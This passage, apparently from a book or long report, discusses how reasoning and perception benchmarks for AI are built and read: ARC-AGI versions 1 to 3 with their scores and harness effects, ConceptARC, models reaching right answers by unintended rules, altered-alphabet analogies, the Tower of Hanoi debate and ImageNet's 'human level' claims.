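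The average person solves most of the puzzles, but not all of them. In 2024, LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that the average person solved about 64% of one public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet's nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 people, and eWeek reported an average score of 60%. ARC Prize (2025) states that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, which shows that each puzzle is fair but does not mean that an ordinary person would score 100%.

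### Hidden puzzles and limits on cost

If the test puzzles were public, developers could train on them, even by accident, since a language model's training text includes much of the internet. The foundation therefore publishes some puzzles for practice and withholds two sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending those puzzles to the developers' servers. It uses the private set only in its contests, where programs run offline and nobody outside sees the puzzles. ARC Prize also has a panel of outside academics to audit its testing, a useful check because five AI laboratories help fund its work.

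A score is hard to interpret without knowing its cost, because a program with unlimited computing power could try an immense number of possible rules. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents a puzzle. At that time, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a program from the company Poetiq scored 54% at $30. The human panel cost $17 a puzzle, mostly in fees for people's time.

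### From 20% to nearly full marks

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The best program in the 2020 contest scored 20%, and by early 2024 the record was only about 34%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) points out that developers had increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold over that period. The 2024 contest raised the best score to 55.5%. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. By June 2026 the record was 98.5%. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since stopped at exactly 98.5%, which suggests that the remaining tasks may be ambiguous or faulty.

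ARC-AGI-2 took much less time. The scores from July 2026 onwards are from *Results*, a table that ARC Prize keeps up to date.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI o1-pro | 1% |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's program, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
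| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so the last step in the table is a single puzzle. Contest scores rose by a similar amount under much tighter limits on computing. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best private-set score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%.

### Why the third version uses games

A grid puzzle leaves less for the solver to work out, because every example is relevant and it is obvious what kind of answer to produce. The first two versions of ARC-AGI are therefore open to a milder form of Chalmers and colleagues' complaint about ready-made descriptions.

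ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles of the earlier versions with 135 simple turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions, so it has to find out what each action does, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and treats only modelling as carried over from the earlier versions.

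In one game, the player must copy a picture shown in the corner. One action rotates a container and another pours paint, so the player must turn the container the right way before pouring. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the first action by its fourth move and the second by its sixth, but never combined them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reports this case from the foundation's study of 160 games played by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves as a result.

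Games also let testers measure how much practice a system needs. Every solver of a grid puzzle gets the same few examples, but each action in a game gives the player a little more experience, so the number of actions roughly measures the experience in Chollet's formula. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presented this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. The comparison counts only practice within the game, not what a model learned in training.

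The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human took by the number the machine took, then squaring the result. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the machine needed 20, the machine scores 25% for the level. If it needed 40, it scores about 6%. The machine gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the human, and later levels count for more than early ones.

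This makes a low score easy to misread. A system that completed every level with four times the human number of actions would score below 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, takes a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, which does not follow. The 100% figure for people is also on a different scale, since it means that people completed every game, not that they all matched the second-best player.

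The scores below come from the foundation's own tests, which use the same harness for every company. A harness is the software that feeds a model tasks and manages its memory and tools.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
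| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The first figure is a later correction. The best score announced on release day was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, and people disagree about which figure to quote.

Solving the same levels in fewer moves is probably not the main reason for the rise, although halving the number of actions quadruples the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines to solve games eventually but to need much more exploration than people. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The median is an easier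 standard than the second-best of ten, but by either standard Astra's play was far from the aimless play of the spring.

A model that does well on puzzles can still do poorly on games. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The games are scored more harshly, but the gap would still be surprising if both tests measured the same ability.

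### Reasoning at length

Early language models answered a puzzle directly, producing the output grid square by square. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, such models scored 0%. Models that now score above 90% first write out a long chain of reasoning, in which they can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails.

Developers train this ability with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The problems could be grid puzzles but don't have to be, since habits such as checking a guess against every example are also useful in mathematics and programming. Anthropic has not explained the jump to 30.2%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) suggests that training on similar games may have contributed.

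ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its score varied widely between them. On the common harness, it scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning turned off, however, it scored 35.2%, better than at low effort. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 for the whole test, compared with roughly $50,000 with reasoning off. A plausible reason is that more reasoning before each move leads to fewer useless moves.

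While playing the games, Astra made up a shorthand for its notes. It used this to record the position of each object, what each control did and the exact order of the next few moves, such as lengthening one part of a mechanism before shortening another. Astra seems to have worked out a rule from a few cases and then used it to plan, which is much closer to abstract reasoning than anything in the 2018 experiments.

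### Searching for a program

Another approach treats each puzzle as a small programming problem. The winning program in the 2020 contest tried different combinations of simple, hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or picking out a shape. It kept any combination that turned every example input into the right output, then ran it on the test input. The invented puzzle above needs about three steps: find the grey shapes, choose the largest, and paint it in the colour of the corner.

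With 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences of three operations and ten billion of five. A blind search therefore runs out of time on puzzles with several interacting rules, which ARC-AGI-2 emphasises.

A language model can make the search much shorter by suggesting likely programs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's system, which uses a commercial model to write code for the puzzle, runs the code, checks the result, has the model repair any errors, and combines several independent attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) identifies such loops of trying, checking and revising as a common feature of the best entries in 2025. The loops are possible because the puzzle's examples include known outputs, and a program that fails to reproduce one of them is wrong.

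Systems use the same method in games. ARC Prize reports that the leading entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest in mid-2026, from the company Tufa Labs, was a small open model that played by writing and running code. When researchers gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

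### Training during the test

Some contest programs keep changing after their initial training, unlike the frozen models that Hassabis complains about. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5% in 2024, helped develop test-time training, in which the program adjusts its network separately for each puzzle.

Three examples are too few to train on, so the program first makes more. It can rotate and reflect each grid, which gives eight versions, and swap the colours, which gives thousands. The puzzle's rule usually survives these changes. The program then hides one output at a time, trains the network to predict it from the remaining examples, and finally uses the network to predict the puzzle's answer. It normally discards this training before the next puzzle, so the network learns during the test but does not accumulate experience from puzzle to puzzle.

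The method also depends on knowledge that people supplied. An engineer who decides that rotations and colour swaps leave a rule intact is building important knowledge about grid puzzles into the program. Under Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation, the engineer deserves some of the credit.

### High scores from very small systems

A neural network's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Large language models have many billions. ARC Prize lists Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau as the winner of the first prize for a paper in the 2025 contest, for a network with about 7 million parameters. A rough answer goes through the network repeatedly and is improved each time. The network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than most large language models managed when ARC-AGI-2 came out.

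Another 2025 entry, CompressARC, has only about 76,000 parameters and does no training before it is given a puzzle. It searches for the answer that allows the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the examples. This idea is close to the use of program lengths in Chollet's formula. CompressARC solved about 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By late 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal, close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier.

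None of these small systems can hold a conversation or plan a trip, so a system can get a respectable score on the grid puzzles without being general in DeepMind's sense. It must still work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, which the networks of 2018 could not do, but a specialised system can acquire that ability for coloured grids alone. A forecaster who reads a high ARC-AGI-2 score as a sign of general ability needs other evidence that the system can work out unfamiliar rules outside the grid puzzles.

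The games are harder to beat with specialised engineering, at least when the engineer has not seen them. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Contest entrants have since found methods that transfer better to unfamiliar games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a program that had to run offline, but nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

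The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas. It would then measure something closer to the originality that Hassabis asks for, and depend less on skill at finding a rule hidden in a grid.

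## What a pass or a failure on a reasoning test shows

ARC-AGI scores are based on correct grids and completed games, so a tester who sees only the score can credit a system with a rule it did not use. This makes machine reasoning look closer than it is. In the invented puzzle about painting the largest shape, a program might get every square right by painting the tallest shape, if the largest shape is also the tallest. The tester can also conclude that a system lacks a rule when it only misread the picture, which makes machine reasoning look further away than it is. A program that knows to paint the largest shape might see that shape as two separate pieces, paint a different shape and get no credit.

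### Testing a concept many times

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tried to prevent the first mistake by testing each concept in many forms. They wrote puzzles in Chollet's format around 16 concepts, with ten puzzles for each concept and three test inputs for each puzzle. For the concept of sameness, one puzzle requires the solver to keep only the objects that share a shape, another to keep only the lines that run in the same direction, and a third to compare the two halves of a grid and copy both if they match. A program might solve one of these puzzles with a trick that works only there, but if it solves nearly all of them, it probably has the concept.

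The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, who got 83% to 97% of the test inputs right, depending on the concept, with three guesses at each. The program that won the 2020 ARC contest scored 77% on extending something to a boundary but 23% on copying. GPT-4 scored between 3% and 33%, depending on the concept. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives overall scores of 91% for people, 52% for the contest program and 25% for GPT-4.

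### Right answers from unintended rules

Two years later, language models had roughly caught up with people on the same puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on all 480 test inputs, with one try at each. The models saw the puzzles once as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and once as pictures. They had to produce the grid and state the rule in words. In the runs reported below, they could also write and run code.

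The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. They classed a rule as intended if it used the idea the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted every example using some other pattern, and wrong if it did not fit the examples. The last column gives the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule, for models given text and people given pictures.

| Solver | Correct, text | Correct, pictures | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
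|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 7.3% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits only stand for colours, so their order means nothing. In another puzzle, the task is to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works unless a shape higher in the stack fills a smaller share.

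A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, its grid followed the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. Sorting the rules into categories also took judgement. When four people independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85% on average. The models were also inconsistent. Over three runs of 48 test inputs, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases. It would therefore be wrong to say that o3 "solves" a given puzzle by a shortcut, as if it had one settled method.

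The comparison with people is weaker than the table suggests, because the people saw pictures rather than rows of digits. With digits, they might have started sorting them too, but nobody has tested this. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Excluding those rules raises the human figure to about 9%, still less than half of Claude's.

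A follow-up test on a newer model shows how much the digits matter. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI puzzles in their usual form and with every digit replaced by a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, which left the rules of the puzzles unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had trained on ARC puzzles written in digits. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process. On either explanation, the usual score overstates how well GPT-5.2 finds rules in unfamiliar material. But the model kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1, so the digits cannot account for most of that score.

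### Ten test inputs for each rule

Some puzzles have so few plausible answers that a solver can miss the intended rule and still do well. In one that Beger and colleagues describe, the answer is a line either along the top or down the right side. o3's rule ignored what decides between the two, so it would be right about half the time. With a single test input, a tester can hardly tell a lucky answer from understanding.

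More test inputs make it easier to tell a solver that has the right rule from one that uses a shortcut. A shortcut that works half the time has a 50% chance of getting one input right and about a 0.1% chance of getting ten out of ten. A solver that has the right rule but makes a mistake in one grid out of 20 has a 95% chance of getting one input right and about a 60% chance of getting all ten. The solver with the right rule is therefore only about twice as likely as the shortcut to get one input right, but about 600 times as likely to get all ten.

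*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) applied this idea to 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. A program generated the puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs, and people checked them all. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the test inputs correctly. It got at least one input right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

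If the model had either grasped each rule perfectly or missed it completely, it would have got all ten inputs right on 63% of the puzzles. If it had had an independent 63% chance of getting each input right, it would have got all ten right on about 1%. The actual figure was 23%, which means that the model had a reliable rule for a good many puzzles. For many others, it had a partial rule, or had the right rule but sometimes misapplied it.

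Qwen3.5-27B did worst on concepts that require comparing or counting. It scored 36% on same and different and 33% on counting, compared with 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid. The convolutional networks of 2018 also had trouble with sameness, though they learned from images and this model read digits.

The language models tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The original puzzles have been on the internet since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. Some of the new puzzles may also be harder. Counting puzzles, for example, now require the solver to draw the count as stripes over the input. Mondorf and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, so their figures are a poor guide to the commercial models that lead the ARC-AGI tables. They also have no figures for how often people, who also make mistakes, get all ten inputs right.

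Their most interesting result for Chollet's theory came from a network of 18 million parameters trained only on these puzzles. It got all ten test inputs right on 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and on 58% when given 24, which was far more than any of the language models. The network can learn the rules, but it needs eight times as many examples to do it well.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the examples. In up to 73% of comparisons, two puzzles that required the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two that did not. Chance would give 50%. Restricting the comparison to puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure only to 72%. The model therefore represents something more abstract than the look of the grids, although the researchers have not shown that it uses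 this representation to produce its answers.

### Right rules and misread pictures

The models in Beger and colleagues' table scored very badly on the picture puzzles by the usual marking, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for 29%. The figures were about 24% and 6% for Gemini, and 14% and 7% for Claude. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object in slightly the wrong place or confused two colours. When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but its share of intended rules fell by only about 17 points, from 57% to 40%.

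Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, designed an experiment to separate reading a picture from working out a rule. It has two stages:

1. A model sees each picture by itself and describes it in words. It cannot compare pictures at this stage, so the description cannot give away the rule.
2. A model gets all the pictures together with their descriptions, works out the rule and answers.

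The descriptions helped on all three sets of puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, which uses small coloured grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver works out what one group of drawings has in common that another group lacks. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, where the solver works out which objects make a board light up. With descriptions written by GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% on ACRE, compared with 93% for GPT-4o without help. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from how well they read the pictures.

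The researchers also read samples of the models' written reasoning and classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. They attribute about 80% of the failures to perception. In the ordinary version of Mini-ARC, perception errors accounted for 39 of 44 failures.

A model with perfect sight might have solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles it failed. Counting only the first error favours perception as the explanation, because a model that misreads the examples isn't fairly tested on finding the rule. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced the misreadings in the sample from 39 to 24, but failures to find the rule rose from four to nine, and GPT-4o still failed about four puzzles in five. The instructions for the first stage also told the model to look for features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Chalmers and colleagues would object that choosing these features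 is already part of the reasoning.

The finding applies directly only to puzzles shown as pictures. Beger and colleagues point out that nearly all published ARC scores come from text, so poor visual perception cannot explain why language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out. Text creates a different reading problem, because a shape that is obvious in a picture is hard to recognize when its squares are spread over several rows of digits. Wang and colleagues note that people also find the puzzles much harder as text. Both models in their experiment are now old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

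### The dispute over altered alphabets

A similar argument about false failures concerns letter puzzles that Hofstadter invented. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what does "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most puzzles of this kind, and concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy.

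The ordinary alphabet appears often in a model's training text, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the solver an alphabet in which some letters had changed places, or a list of symbols in a set order. In one of their alphabets, "b" comes after "t", so if "i j k l" changes to "i j k m", then "q r s t" should change to "q r s b".

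On simple puzzles, people remained accurate with the invented alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal alphabet. On complicated puzzles, both people and models did badly, even with the normal alphabet. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the invented alphabets, so their errors did not come simply from misunderstanding those alphabets.

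Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attributed the models' errors to difficulty with counting. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find the position of each letter in a list, and language models of the time counted badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's. Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 46% followed a reasonable alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

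The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could find the relation once it no longer had to count, although the test with code used only 120 puzzles. Counting does not explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found. They also used puzzles in which the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place, people did as well as before but the models did much worse, even though the change does not seem to require extra counting. Replacing the digits with symbols, however, made little difference to people or models. The models seem to have relied on familiar material in some tasks and not in others.

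Neither side tested models trained to reason at length, so the dispute currently covers only systems that developers replaced long ago. GPT-5.2, a newer model, lost part of its score when Beger and colleagues swapped the symbols in a different kind of puzzle, which suggests that reasoning models can still depend on familiar notation.

### Puzzles that take thousands of moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared models that reason at length, from Anthropic and DeepSeek, with counterparts that answer directly. They used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One is the Tower of Hanoi, which gets harder with each added disk. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

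On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. The Apple team concluded that longer reasoning delays the collapse in accuracy but doesn't remove the fundamental limitations.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes much of the collapse to the test. (One author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) According to the reply, some puzzles had no solution, others required longer answers than the models could write, and solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

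The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the last point. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The same simple method works for any number of disks. Suppose a model applies this method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. Although its method doesn't change, it will solve the three-disk puzzle 99% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle practically never.

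The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves, so that a tester can distinguish understanding the puzzle from carrying out every move. But the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, so a model could pass by writing it from memory, without understanding the puzzle. A version with an altered rule, such as a fourth peg that only some disks may use, would be a better test.

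The Apple result matters for some forecasts even if the critics are right, because most definitions of AGI include reliability over long tasks. An accountant who understands every rule but gets one entry in a thousand wrong cannot be left alone with a large set of books. A forecaster can count the collapse as evidence about reliability without counting it as evidence about abstraction.

The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have managed some very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, a video game that takes thousands of moves. This makes it less plausible that models are generally unable to keep going over long tasks. It does not settle how a current model would do on Apple's puzzles, because a player can recover from a bad move in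 Pokémon, whereas one bad move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution.

### One model, two harnesses

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, with a different harness for each.

OpenAI had found part of the reason in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

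OpenAI then ran the public games with settings that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and had it summarise a long history instead of losing the start. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games if scored the same way. OpenAI sells access to these settings and has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect in its own tests of Astra.

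ARC Prize calls its two versions the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model selects what to write down and carries only those notes forward. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these features keep its hidden reasoning and summarise long histories.

The two famous scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, the maximum for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. At the maximum level, Astra scored 98.6% under the Provider Adapter, so the difference in effort hardly matters. More surprisingly, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than its best score under the Standard harness. The score depended more on whether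 the model could keep track of a game than on how much it reasoned before each move.

The lower score measures how well Astra plays with only its own notes, in conditions that allow a fair comparison with other companies' models. The higher one measures how well it plays with the memory its developer designed, which is closer to what a customer gets. The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because a model that finds a rule but then forgets it will still fail under the Standard harness. But choosing what to write down is also a useful ability, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

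Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%, and many news reports, including TNW's, set that beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain. Even the 99.9% comes only from small, closed worlds, in which the same action always has the same effect and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize cites these limits as a reason for not calling Astra an AGI.

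### Checks that make a score informative

A tester should take a pass as evidence that a model has found the rule only if the puzzle is new to the model and the model succeeds on several test inputs that share the rule but differ in everything else. ARC Prize's hidden sets meet the first condition as well as any test can when its puzzles are sent to a company's servers. The games of ARC-AGI-3 partly meet the second, because each has several levels and a trick that works on the first will often fail on a later one. The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 do less to rule out a lucky shortcut. Asking the model to state the rule in words provides evidence that correct grids alone cannot, but people have to read the answers, which is slow, and two readers will sometimes disagree.

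A failure needs different checks. The tester should confirm that the puzzle has a solution, that the answer fits within the model's output limit, and that the model can correctly report what is in the picture or grid. Running the test again with a better memory, or with code for counting, shows whether the model lacked the ability the test is meant to measure. If the score jumps, as GPT-4's did with code and Astra's did with the Provider Adapter, the first result mostly measured something else. People may then disagree about whether the help was fair, since the people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad and no program to write code in. The answer depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. A company deciding whether to buy the system will let it use every available tool, but a psychologist comparing minds may not.

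The easiest check is to change a puzzle's surface while keeping its rule. Replacing ten digits with ten symbols takes one line of code, and it lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 by about a third. GPT-5.2 had scored only 23% on those puzzles before the swap. Repeating the swap on a model that now scores 95% would show how much of the gain since then depends on the usual notation.

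## Machine perception in the laboratory and in use

The belief that machines had nearly mastered perception came largely from one contest, in which programs named the objects in photographs. In 2015 a program made fewer errors on the contest's pictures than a trained person had. In 2026 the best general models read text as well as people do, but they still miscount objects and fail to follow lines that cross. Driverless taxis, which depend on machine vision, served only five parts of the United States at the start of 2026.

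### The person behind the 5% figure

The organisers of ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li's photograph collection, ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. Programs trained on more than a million labelled pictures, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A picture may show several things but has only one official label, so the organisers allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only if all were wrong.

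*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) measured human accuracy using expert annotators who had learned most of the categories, which include 120 kinds of dog. One of them, Andrej Karpathy, got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong, while Google's GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of them wrong. A second annotator labelled a smaller sample and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error rate on those pictures, so "human level" referred to Karpathy's error rate. Both annotators labelled 204 of the pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

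In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94%, which they believed was the first to beat the human figure, Karpathy's 5.1%. The difference was 0.16 percentage points. Karpathy's score came from a sample of 1,500 pictures, so chance alone could have moved it by about one point either way, and nobody could tell whether the system or Karpathy was better.

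Many of the human errors also had little to do with eyesight. People confused similar breeds or forgot that a category existed, although the annotation software showed 13 example pictures beside each category name. A computer can easily store all 1,000 names. The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and their network missed letter openers 49% of the time.

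The official labels are another problem. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports a study in which people judged several possible labels for each picture. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they chose another label at least as often as the official one. A program can therefore lose marks for a sensible answer, or gain them by learning the habits of the people who built the collection.

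The 2015 result established that a network could sort photographs into known categories about as reliably as a trained person, provided the photographs came from the same source as its training pictures. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalisation. People who announced that machines could now see were claiming much more than the result had shown.

### Odd angles, bad weather and wrong labels

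People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room. In 2019 researchers released ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing household objects on their sides, from unusual viewpoints and in unexpected places. Others made ImageNet-C by adding noise, blur, fog and snow to ImageNet pictures. Networks that did well in the ImageNet contest did much worse on both sets, though people easily recognize an overturned chair or an object in light fog. Later systems, trained on far larger and more varied collections, lost less accuracy.

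Another way to build a hard test is to collect pictures that existing programs get wrong, but this also collects pictures with wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures are mislabelled and a good program misreads another 50. If a researcher keeps only the program's 100 apparent failures, half of the new test is mislabelled.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label, so a program with perfect sight would score only about 64%. The estimate relies partly on a single annotator's judgement, and correcting for that annotator's measured error rate raises it to 44%. Either way, a low score on ImageNet-Hard is poor evidence that a program sees badly.

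### Basic vision in general models

The ImageNet programs could only choose from a list of names. Chatbots that accept pictures can answer questions about them, which lets researchers test much simpler abilities. The 2024 paper *Vision Language Models Are Blind* introduced BlindTest, which includes questions such as whether two circles overlap. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes its questions as so simple that a sighted person never misses them.

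*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three bins, and the solver must match each item to its bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the wrong line where two crossed and swapped two of the bins.

Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the whole test. Gemini came first among the models with 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The best model got 20.5% on counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, where adults got 100%.

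Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds scored about 40%, Gemini about 45% and six-year-olds about 65%. Three-year-olds therefore got more than half of the questions wrong, although the abstract of *BabyVision* describes the tasks as effortless even for them. The gap between three-year-olds and Gemini amounts to only one question out of 20, so this comparison is much less reliable than the one with adults.

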